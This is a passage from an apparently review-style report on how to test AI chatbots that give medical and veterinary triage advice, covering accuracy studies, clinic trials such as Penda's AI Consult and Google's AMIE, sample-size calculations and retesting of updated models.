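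A post-mortem is possible only if the animal dies and its owner agrees. Testers who use post-mortems for animals that die and phone calls for those that survive should therefore report accuracy separately for each group. A post-mortem identifies the disease but does not show whether the owner could safely have waited until morning, so a test of urgency advice still needs vets' judgement.

### Twenty collapsing dogs

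In *Can ChatGPT diagnose my collapsing dog?*, Abani, De Decker and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the records of 20 dogs. The team, based mainly at the University of Veterinary Medicine in Hannover, chose the dogs at random from a London referral hospital's records, five with each of four conditions that cause sudden episodes. The conditions were two kinds of epilepsy, paroxysmal dyskinesia (bouts of abnormal movement that can look like seizures) and syncope (fainting). All five dogs with structural epilepsy had brain tumours.

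The researchers first entered each dog's details and history, then added the examination findings in a separate chat. A second user repeated both steps with slightly reworded records. The table shows how many dogs in each group of five ChatGPT identified, by the team's count.

| Final diagnosis | Original history | Original history and examination | Reworded history | Reworded history and examination |
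|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiopathic epilepsy | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Structural epilepsy | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Paroxysmal dyskinesia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Syncope | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| All 20 dogs | 11 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With only five dogs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 2 of 5 in the first row runs from 5% to 85%. The rise from 2 to 4 after the examination could easily be chance. It could also come from a change in the opening instruction, which the team switched at that step from "Act as a veterinarian" to a request to act as a board-certified neurologist.

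The score of 5 out of 5 for structural epilepsy overstates how well ChatGPT did. It got credit whenever it listed a brain tumour or another structural problem as a possibility, and it readily gave such lists. Its reply about Milo, a Border Collie with idiopathic epilepsy, is printed in the paper and also lists brain tumours. By the same rule, Milo's case should count as a false positive for structural epilepsy.

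The team published ChatGPT's answers case by case, so readers can count some of the false alarms. On the reworded histories, ChatGPT missed idiopathic epilepsy in all five dogs that had it and named it for two that didn't. With the examination findings added, it gave that diagnosis to two of the five dogs with brain tumours. An owner who believed that diagnosis might well have turned down the scan.

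Abani and colleagues attribute the inconsistent answers to small changes in wording. They may be right, but they seem to have run each version only once, so the answers might have varied even with identical wording. The team acknowledges that the records were notes by clinicians and students, so the "history" columns don't show how ChatGPT would handle an owner's own message. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

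### Newer tests, mostly without animals

There seems to be no published study that gives a 2026 chatbot owners' own descriptions and checks its advice against confirmed diagnoses or outcomes.

Exam results are easier to find. Chu (2024), in *ChatGPT in veterinary medicine*, reports that GPT-4 scored 77% on 495 questions from third-year veterinary courses, compared with 86% for students. Alonso Sousa, Bukhari and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations*, tested nine later models on 250 final-exam questions, and ChatGPT o1 Pro and GPT-4.5 did best. These scores have the same limits as scores on human medical exams.

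*Generative AI in Veterinary Pathology*, a study of skin tumours in dogs, checked a GPT-based tool against the examination of tissue under a microscope, a much firmer reference standard. The tool was right 66.7% of the time by a strict count and 90.2% when partly correct answers also counted. It was helping with laboratory diagnosis, so neither figure applies to an owner describing a lump to a chatbot.

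Testing on invented cases can greatly overstate a model's accuracy. According to Polapragada, AVA, a system that combines a GPT-4-type model with a database of 244 diseases, had the right disease among its top three suggestions for 91.4% of generated records but only 38.6% to 51.5% of real ones. Real notes are messy and inconsistent, and owners' messages are probably no tidier.

The British company Vet-AI has advertised that its triage tool outperformed general chatbots. Improve International's *Vet-AI’s automated triage tool outperforms leading AI models in clinical testing* reports that vets reviewed 48 simulated conversations in April 2025 without knowing which system was which. They scored Vet-AI's model at 81% for accuracy, Gemini 2.0 at 69% and ChatGPT at 50%. Startups Magazine adds that the three stopped asking questions at the right point in 81%, 75% and 56% of cases, respectively.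 All of these percentages match rounded sixteenths, which suggests that each system had 16 conversations. If so, Vet-AI's model scored 13 out of 16 for accuracy against Gemini's 11, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 54% to 96%.

*A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* (Löwe and Löwe, 2026) tests a symptom checker that isn't a language model. Vets entered about 550 diseases for dogs and about 550 for cats, with the signs of each disease. The program asks about one sign at a time, raises or lowers its score for the linked diseases after each yes-or-no answer, and stops when no remaining sign scores highly enough. For the test, a simulated owner answered the program's questions once for every disease.

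When the simulated owner answered perfectly, the program always reached the right disease, usually ranking it first after about 20 questions. When the answers were less dependable, the right disease typically ranked first to sixth for dogs and first to fourth for cats. The test is useful for finding mistakes in the program, and the researchers present it as a step before clinical trials. But the simulated owner's answers came from the same database as the questions, so an error in the vets' list of signs would count as correct. The test also couldn't include an animal whose disease was missing from the database.

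### Answers that people like

In *PetQA*, Kim, Ham and colleagues (2026) scored usefulness and accuracy separately. They collected questions that dog and cat owners had posted on a South Korean website, with answers from 23 verified vets. They put 2,000 written questions to 18 models, and another 2,000 with photos to the 11 that accept images.

GPT-4o rated how helpful each reply was, from 1 to 5, without seeing the vet's answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored factuality by breaking each reply into separate facts and measuring how well they matched the vet's. On the written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.92 for helpfulness, and GPT-4.1 had the best factuality score, 0.569 out of 1. Models did worse on both measures when the question came with a photo, though those questions may have been harder.

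The reference answers used to score factuality came from vets who hadn't examined the animal, and when a vet on the research team checked 100 of them, only 85 were correct. A chatbot that was always right would therefore lose marks on roughly one question in seven, so the low factuality scores don't mean that the models got nearly half the diagnoses wrong.

The factuality score also barely depends on whether a reply includes the vet's diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies averaged 0.607 when they included at least part of the condition the vet had named and 0.571 when they included none of it. They included at least part of it in 510 of 694 cases (73%), but in some of those cases the condition was a sign such as vomiting, which the owner had probably already mentioned.

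The team had also filtered out vets' answers that only recommended a visit to a clinic. Those answers weren't very informative, but they gave the advice an owner needs when a dog has a twisted stomach.

In *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners’ medical questions*, Griot and Ward (2026) asked people which answers they liked. They had one experienced vet and GPT-4o each answer the same two questions from a Reddit forum. Then 201 people, including vets, students and members of the public, rated the answers without being told that a chatbot had written any of them. Of the raters, 68% preferred ChatGPT's answers, and 88% trusted them, compared with 80% for the vet's. The widest gap was in empathy, where ChatGPT's answers scored 4.53 out of 5 and the vet's 3.35.

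Griot and Ward state that nobody checked whether ChatGPT's or the vet's answers were medically right. Members of the public rated the quality of ChatGPT's answers higher than vets and veterinary students did, while the two groups rated the vet's answers about equally. That may mean training helps people notice faults in a well-written reply. The study used only two questions and one vet, so it can't show how people would rate vets and chatbots in general.

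### How owners decide without a chatbot

A chatbot helps an owner who has nobody else to ask only if its advice is better than the owner's own judgement. Farrow's team measured that judgement in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Each of 1,772 UK dog owners read three short descriptions of sick dogs, from a set of 30 based on real veterinary records. For each dog, they guessed the condition and chose how soon to see a vet. They could look things up, but the researchers asked them not to ring their veterinary practice.

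In one of the descriptions, it was 8 o'clock on a Sunday morning and Alfie had vomited every hour through the night. He was known for scavenging and had spent most of a long walk the day before off the lead. He had swallowed something that was stuck in his gut, one of the conditions owners were worst at identifying. They were best at identifying epilepsy, kennel cough, fleas and arthritis.

Fourteen vets decided the right level of urgency by majority vote, with ties going to the more urgent option. In 28.4% of the 5,316 responses, the owner chose less urgent care than the vets had. Owners who used online dog-health groups were less likely to do this, and those who searched the internet were better at naming the condition. Neither finding proves that the sources helped, because more careful owners may be more likely to look things up.

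The 28.4% figure is a rough baseline for a chatbot to beat on the same 30 descriptions, not an estimate of how often owners wait too long. Farrow and colleagues recruited largely through the Royal Veterinary College's social media and dog groups, which probably attracted keener owners than average. They also revised four descriptions after the vets disagreed about the condition, so the set leaves out some of the ambiguity of real cases.

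### A study that an emergency line could run

A study run through an out-of-hours telephone line for pet owners could produce much better evidence at modest cost. Polapragada notes that companies in North America don't need federal approval to release veterinary AI software, so a practice, university or insurer would have to choose to run the study.

The study would include every consecutive call about a new problem in a dog or cat, provided the caller consents to the use of the recording. The researchers would transcribe each call up to the point where the nurse gives advice, then give the transcript to one named version of a chatbot and ask whether the animal needs a vet now, within a day, later, or not at all. Nobody treating the animal would see the reply. Running each transcript only after the animal's follow-up has ended would also keep researchers from holding an unread warning about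 an animal still at risk.

The target condition would be a problem, present at the time of the call, that risked death, lasting damage or severe pain if left until the next day. The reference standard would combine the examining vet's findings with two weeks of follow-up from the practice's records and the owner's account. Schmid, Sexton and colleagues (2026) compared owners' accounts with practice records in *Accuracy of owner-reported diagnoses for dogs enrolled in the Dog Aging Project*. Three vets who don't know what the chatbot or the nurse advised would then classify each case. They would judge a euthanised animal by what the examining vet found rather than by its death, and the study would pay for a post-mortem if the owner agreed.

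The animals that stay at home are the hardest to check. Researchers could offer a random 200 of them a free examination the same day. Farrow and colleagues put an ordinary UK consultation at £40 to £60, so this would cost around £10,000, or more at night.

Researchers can size the study using *Clinical Urgency of After-Hours Presentations of Dogs and Cats* (Wizenty and Doherr, 2026), which classified 4,579 out-of-hours visits to a Berlin practice in 2021. It rated 12.7% of the visits as immediately life-threatening and 22.4% as either that or very urgent. If the chatbot recognizes about 90% of emergencies, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 emergencies.

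| What the study measures | Visits needed | Time at the Berlin practice's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate emergencies, dogs and cats together | 1,100 | 12 weeks |
| Immediate or very urgent cases, dogs and cats together | 625 | 7 weeks |
| Immediate emergencies, cats alone | 3,600, of which 1,100 are cats | 41 weeks |

The last row assumes that emergencies are as common in cat visits as in all visits. Wizenty and Doherr found them more common in cats than in dogs, so the actual time would be somewhat shorter.

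These figures count only visits, but some people who call a telephone line never come in. If half of the callers stay at home, 1,100 visits means 2,200 calls. Suppose the chatbot flags 126 of the 140 emergencies among the visitors, a sensitivity of 90%, and the free examinations find no emergency in the 200 animals checked at home. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the 1,100 animals at home could still have been emergencies, or about 16. If the chatbot had missed all of those, its sensitivity would be 81%. The two-week follow-up should reveal most such cases, so losing touch with owners would do more damage than a slightly smaller sample.

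Two additions would take almost no extra effort. The nurse could begin each call by asking what the owner would have done if nobody had answered, which would give a baseline like Farrow's for real animals. The researchers could also run the chatbot twice, once on the caller's opening words alone and once on everything said before the nurse's advice. The second result will probably be better, because the nurse's questions draw out facts that the owner might never have typed. The difference would show how much a chatbot's advice depends on asking good questions, though not whether the chatbot would have asked them.

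## Prospective studies and trials with real patients

In the emergency-line study, nobody treating an animal would see the chatbot's advice. Such a study can show how often the advice is right, but not whether it would help the animals, because advice helps only if it changes what somebody does and the change improves the outcome.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people with symptoms, the chatbot catches 18 of 20 emergencies. Suppose 12 of those 18 people would have gone to hospital anyway, three of the other six follow the advice, and arriving sooner makes a difference to two of those three. The chatbot, with 90% sensitivity, has then helped 2 people in 1,000 and advised 196 to make a needless trip. Catching all 20 emergencies might help nobody else, if the extra two people would have gone to hospital without the chatbot.

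### Three stages of testing

Researchers usually bring a system into real care in three stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent testing | The system gives advice about real patients, and nobody sees it | Accuracy on real cases and the number of false alarms | What people would do with the advice |
| Small supervised study | Patients or clinicians use the system while someone watches for danger | Whether people can use it, and which common problems arise | Rare harms, or whether patients do better |
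| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the system | Whether people who get it do better than people who don't | Effects too small or rare for the size of the trial |

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built to allow silent testing. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. In "shadow mode", it stores its warnings without showing them to clinicians.

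A young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after seeing a clinician who had only the shadow version of the tool. The tool had stored several red warnings about the patient's heart and lungs. Showing the clinician these warnings might not have prevented the death. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen also died, in the group whose clinicians had the tool switched on. The tool had recommended oxygen, but Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician saw the warning, because red alerts weren't yet appearing reliably. A silent test would score the warnings in both cases as correct.

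A public chatbot is harder to test silently, because its questions affect what the user says next.

### What DECIDE-AI asks for

For the second stage, researchers can follow DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist that an international group of experts published in 2022. It covers early studies in which an AI system can affect the care of real patients. Of its 27 items, 17 are specific to AI.

Researchers should report the system's intended use and exact version, what information it received and how its output appeared on the screen. They should describe the people using it, including any training, as carefully as they describe the patients. They should also explain how they defined and looked for serious errors, and how often and why users departed from the system's advice. If they changed the system during the study, they should report when and why, and whether the results changed afterwards.

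The checklist treats a comparison group as optional, because early studies are usually too small to show that patients do better.

### A hundred patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. The supervised study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care clinic in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and their doctor or nurse practitioner then received the transcript and a summary.

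The patients were adults with a single complaint whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. They had to have English as their main language and own a computer, since the supervision didn't work on a phone. The team excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Of 1,452 urgent visits during the study, 140 patients agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat and 100 finished. Two chats ended because the patient wanted help with a pregnancy or mental health problem that the booking hadn't mentioned, and a public chatbot will often get such requests.

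A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen, and had to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the chat, asked to stop, or might be harmed by what AMIE wrote. Afterwards the doctor corrected any mistakes. The team paused after the first ten patients to review all the data.

No supervisor stopped a conversation, though by the rule of three the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Supervisors spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. A chatbot without a supervisor would have to do the first two itself, so the safety result reflects the work of both AMIE and the supervisors.

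Three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions settled each patient's diagnosis by reading the records eight weeks after the appointment. The results cover the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

| AMIE's list included the final diagnosis | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In first place | 55 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 | 75% |
| Anywhere in the list (up to seven) | 88 | 90% |

These figures may be too high. The clinician who made the diagnosis had usually seen AMIE's list beforehand, so AMIE could have influenced the diagnosis it was later scored against. This problem, called incorporation bias, could explain why AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for the 52 patients whose diagnosis was not confirmed by a test, though their complaints may also have been milder and easier to diagnose. The eight-week wait reduces the bias only if something happens in that time to reveal a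 mistaken diagnosis.

Doctors who didn't know which diagnoses and treatment plans were AMIE's and which were the clinic's also rated both. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinic's plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they had examined the patients and could read their records as well as AMIE's transcript. But with 98 patients and no margin set in advance, the study can't establish that AMIE was non-inferior.

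Brodeur and colleagues also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through the study because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the 90% figure combines results from both models. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether AMIE improved the appointments. The study also can't estimate AMIE's sensitivity for emergencies, because no participant went on to emergency care.

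### Fewer errors on paper at Penda

Penda switched AI Consult on for a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

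| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Penda phoned patients eight days later, and fewer than four in ten answered. Among those who did, 4.3% of the group without the tool and 3.8% of the group with it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or an upset stomach recover even if the treatment plan is poor, so a large drop in errors may barely change how patients feel.

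The raters also judged only what clinicians had written. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about a fifth longer than those of colleagues without it, which can make care look better. The raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

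### Doctors who saw the patient and doctors who read the notes

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, tested whether better notes mean better decisions. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then saw each patient separately and provided the actual care, so no patient received the model's advice.

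The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and found the comments helpful. University physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients, and who also didn't know which plan was which, found little or no improvement. The model's comments led workers to drop some laboratory tests for malaria that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that turned out negative. The workers didn't detect significantly more disease.

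The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Having a person check the advice protects patients only if that person can tell good advice from bad.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that followed at Penda. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two doctors who didn't know which group the patient was in judged each case.

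Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

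Clinicians' notes improved again in the trial reported in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for both. The headline refers to these ratings, but patients' outcomes didn't change significantly. Given the Nigerian results, ratings of written plans are weak evidence of better care.

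The benefit may have been lost because clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's red warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases.

Michigan Public (2026) reported the trial along with the story of a clinician, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a child's illness. "That child would have just gone home," she says, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her account is consistent with the trial's results. Fourteen patients died or were hospitalized in the AI group and 17 in the other, far too few to show whether the tool occasionally saves a child. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

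Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, suggests that future trials may need to measure the process of care or combine several outcomes. Combining outcomes seems safer.

### Trials of chatbots that patients use

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist in China and writes the specialist a report. They randomly assigned patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist, and included 2,069 of them in the analysis. Patients who used it alone had consultations 28.7% shorter on average than those who didn't use it (3.1 minutes against 4.4) and rated communication with the doctor higher (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5).

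The chatbot saved the doctor about a minute per patient, even after allowing for the time spent reading its report. That is a lot in a four-minute consultation. The whole process took longer for patients who used the chatbot, though, because they had already spent 3.5 minutes with it. Doctors rated its reports much more useful than the usual ones, but the usual ones gave only the patient's age and sex.

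The researchers found no detectable change in what doctors wrote about diagnosis, tests or treatment. This eases the worry that doctors would copy the chatbot, but it also leaves little reason to expect better health, except through better communication. None of the main outcomes in this trial or in the community trial by Li and colleagues measured health.

The published trials therefore leave open whether a public chatbot, used at home by someone deciding whether to get help, makes that person safer.

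### A trial of a public chatbot

A health service or insurer that already has a symptom page could run such a trial.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | Members who agreed to it while well, and who later open the page about a new problem of their own or their child's |
| Who doesn't | People who call an ambulance straight away |
| Chatbot group | One named version, on any phone or computer |
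| Comparison group | The existing page and telephone line, plus anything else people choose to use, which the researchers record |
| Assignment | By household, when someone first opens the page |
| Primary outcome | Emergencies that reached care too late, per 1,000 people assigned |
| Unnecessary visits | Emergency visits that could safely have waited, with the largest acceptable increase set beforehand |
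| People who stay at home | Calls on days 3 and 14, repeated daily until someone answers, and six weeks of hospital and death records |
| Judges | Two doctors who don't know the person's group, and a third if they disagree |
| Safety | An independent board that can stop the trial |

Both groups would first see a short list of danger signs and the emergency number. This may make the chatbot's effect look smaller, but withholding the list would be wrong.

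Assigning people to a group when they ask a question keeps the trial to a workable size. If researchers instead offered the chatbot to half of a city, many people would never open it. At the Chinese hospital mentioned earlier, only 17% of patients used the chatbot they were offered. If the other 83% gain nothing, the average benefit among everyone offered the chatbot is 17% of the benefit to those who use it, and the trial needs about 35 times as many people as one in which everyone uses it. Assigning whole households to the same group stops a couple from comparing two kinds of advice about the same child.

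Assigning whole clinics makes sense when staff have to change how they work, but it requires many more patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.006 between patients of the same clinician. If the correlation within clinics were the same and each clinic had 2,000 people asking, the design effect would be about 12.

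The primary outcome counts late emergencies among everyone assigned, because the share of emergency patients who arrive in time can be biased. If a chatbot sends more people to hospital, doctors will also find more mild emergencies that would have passed unnoticed at home. Those patients arrived in time, so they raise this share even if nobody benefited. A panel should set the time limit for each condition before the trial begins.

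Suppose 20 in 1,000 people asking have an emergency, and with the usual sources 8 of them arrive too late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 6 per 1,000, the trial needs

people per group = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.008 and *p*₂ is 0.006. That comes to about 27,000 people per group. Unnecessary visits are much more common, so the same trial would measure them precisely. If 10% of each group made one, the interval for the difference would be about half a percentage point either side.

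Records alone would miss someone who recovered slowly or went to a private clinic, but following up people at home takes persistence. In Penda's first study, fewer than four in ten patients answered the routine call on day 8. In the later trial, research assistants kept calling every day, and the team lost track of fewer than 1% of patients. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is a poor measure of quality. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group got the medicine they wanted.

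The safety board in the Kenyan trial reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and learned of every serious event within 48 hours. A trial of a public chatbot needs two kinds of stopping rule. The first pauses enrolment after a single dangerous answer, such as telling someone with plain signs of a stroke to wait, until doctors have reviewed the conversation. The second compares the groups. After 10,000 people in each, the researchers would expect about 80 late emergencies with the usual sources, and the board could stop the trial if the chatbot group had 108 or more, a gap of about two standard errors. With four such reviews, a chatbot that was no worse than the usual sources would still reach the stopping threshold in roughly 6% of trials. That false alarm rate is reasonable, because missing a real harm would leave people using a harmful product.

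A trial for pet owners could follow the same plan, with vets as judges. It would also have to record why an owner didn't take an animal to the vet, since some owners may get good advice but be unable to afford the visit.

### Are trials too slow?

Companies replace their models every few months, so a trial may describe a product that no longer exists. The Kenyan trial tested an old model, GPT-4o, but enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, from April to July 2025. The journal received the paper in December and published it the following June, so most of the delay came after enrollment ended. Korom and colleagues posted their results online about three months after the final patient visits in their study. Researchers who finish the analysis plan beforehand and publish straight away could report on a version that people still use.

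Some findings also remain useful after the model is replaced. A newer model might catch illnesses that GPT-4o missed, and the Kenyan result can't rule out that a newer model would help patients more. But nearly all of GPT-4o's red warnings were already sound, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them. A more accurate model won't fix that by itself. It is also useful to know how many emergencies arrive late without a chatbot, whichever model comes next. A product that changes during the trial is a harder problem, and the team should prevent such changes or at least record them.

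Supervised studies can be slower than trials. The Boston team needed seven months for 100 patients, partly because a doctor had to watch each one.

### When the alternative is no care

Many people have no doctor to ask. Li and colleagues report 2.77 general practitioners per 10,000 people in China and 0.9 in eastern Africa, against 12.8 in western Europe. About four in five of their participants considered the chatbot more useful than their usual primary care. It would be unfair to reject a chatbot in such places for doing worse than a good doctor nobody there can see.

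But people without a doctor usually ask relatives or a pharmacist, search the web, or wait. In the Oxford trial, people who used such ordinary sources chose the right action as often as those with a chatbot. Advice to go to hospital also does little for someone who can't reach one. So an equally accurate chatbot could help less where care is scarce, even though the need is greater there.

AI advice doesn't necessarily help much where existing care is poor. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might achieve more where standards of care are lower than Penda's. But in Kano, the health workers had less training than clinical officers and their plans had serious gaps, and the model's comments still hardly improved their decisions.

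If a trial in a remote district finds that a chatbot is better than no advice, that justifies using it there, but not closing a nurse's telephone line in a city, because the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a nurse.

Few services can introduce a chatbot in every district at once. They can choose the order by lottery, which allows a fair comparison between districts that have the chatbot and those still waiting. No district waits longer than the rollout requires, which addresses the worry that a trial would withhold the chatbot from people who have nothing else. Assigning whole districts takes many more people than assigning households, but a national rollout reaches enough.

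## Monitoring after release and retesting updated models

A national rollout can take years, and the company may replace the chatbot's model several times before the last district gets it. Alvira Tyagi, the second author of the ChatGPT Health test, told Digital Health that "these systems are changing quickly". Each replacement is a new index test, because an accuracy figure applies only to the version tested. The company may have trained the new model on different data, written new hidden instructions or made it ask fewer questions, and any of these changes can affect who gets sent to hospital.

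### How old the evidence is

Much of the best evidence published in 2026 concerns models that were already out of date by December.

| Study | Models | Testing ended | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford trial with the public | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | October 2024 | 26 months |
| Kenyan clinic trial | GPT-4o | July 2025 | 17 months |
| Boston study of AMIE | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | November 2025 | 13 months |
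| ChatGPT Health test | gpt-5-mini | January 2026 | 11 months |

By December the strongest models on sale were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Even CARE-Bench, one of the newer tests, included nothing later than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Patients may also not be using a company's strongest model. ChatGPT Health was built for medical questions, yet in January it ran on one of OpenAI's smaller models.

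Error rates go out of date first, along with rankings of companies. The 52% under-triage figure from January describes neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Health in ChatGPT, the space for sharing medical records covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

Findings about people, such as the Oxford users' tendency to pass over correct suggestions, last longer than findings about a particular model version. Old failures are worth keeping as test questions. Testers should give every later version the asthma and ketoacidosis cases in which ChatGPT Health told patients to wait, along with new cases of the same conditions.

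Newer models are probably better at naming illnesses. Their advice on urgency is harder to predict, because it also depends on how cautious the company wants the chatbot to be. If users complain about needless alarms, the company might make the next version more reassuring, which could cause it to miss more urgent cases even as its medical knowledge improves. A good result for an old version is a reason to expect the new one to do well, but the new one still needs testing.

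### Retesting each new version

In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, asked for comments on how to oversee devices that use generative AI. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the ideas include periodic benchmarking and monitoring for falling performance. The FDA hasn't set out a procedure, but the methods in earlier sections are enough to build one.

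Testers need a private bank of cases, such as 400 emergencies and 400 non-emergencies from medical records that have never been online. They should keep the messages, settings, scripted answers and scoring rule the same for every version, and save every reply. When a new version arrives, they run the same cases and score its replies together with the old version's saved replies. Scoring them together matters if a language model does the scoring, because that model may have changed too.

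Suppose the results for the 400 emergencies are these.

| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches it | 348 | 12 |
| Old version misses it | 20 | 20 |

Sensitivity rose from 90% to 92%, and the paired interval for the change runs from 0.8 points worse to 4.8 points better. If the testers had decided beforehand to block any version that might be more than two points worse, this one would pass. They would also need a separate limit for non-emergencies.

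Even when an updated chatbot scores better on average, clinicians should still read the cases that only the new version missed. If nine of 12 such cases involve babies, the update has probably made the chatbot more dangerous for babies. Some of the 12 may be due to chance, and running the old version twice before it is retired shows how many results change without any update.

If testers compare each version only with the one before it, small losses can add up unnoticed. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all be within a two-point margin, but together they would lower the score by 7.5 points. Testers should therefore also compare every version with one fixed baseline.

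A company can change a product without changing its name, so testers should also rerun the bank of test cases every month. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Testers can follow any alarm with a test on a second set of cases. Both sets would then have to give a false alarm in the same month, which lowers the yearly chance to about 3%. A confirmed alarm should trigger an action chosen in advance, such as going back to the previous version or adding a warning for the affected symptoms.

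Test cases also leak, because anyone who types one into a public chatbot gives it to the company. OpenAI has promised not to train its models on ChatGPT Health conversations, as TechTarget reports, but testers can't check that from outside. They can replace a fifth of their cases every few months and immediately drop any that appear online. They should run the current version on the new cases before the next update, so that both versions can be compared on the same cases. If testers choose at random which cases to use and which to hold back, a much higher score on the used cases suggests a leak, as in the memorisation check by Wu's team.

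Many health apps run on another company's model, and the app's maker may not know when that model changes. The FDA asked how makers could detect such changes, and its suggestions include contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The simplest contract would require the model's supplier to give notice of any change and enough time to rerun the question bank.

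### Finding errors that nobody reports

A private bank of test questions covers only the kinds of cases its writers thought of. Finding other errors requires looking at real use, but most users never tell the company what happened after they got advice.

Clinicians can review a random sample of conversations about symptoms. The sample has to come from all such conversations, not only those that drew a complaint. Software will usually have to pick out these conversations, so reviewers should also read some that it rejected. Users should know that clinicians may read their messages, and the company should remove names first.

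A reviewer sees only what the user typed, so the company also needs to learn how things turned out. It can ask a random sample of users what they did and what a doctor or vet found, first a few days later and again after two weeks, and keep calling those who don't answer.

Linking conversations to health records would cover people who never reply to follow-up. ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare both launched in January 2026 and let users connect their medical records, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. If users gave separate consent, independent researchers could use the same connection to count how many people needed urgent treatment within three days of the chatbot reassuring them. People who connect their records may differ from other users, and records miss some outcomes, so linkage works best alongside follow-up calls.

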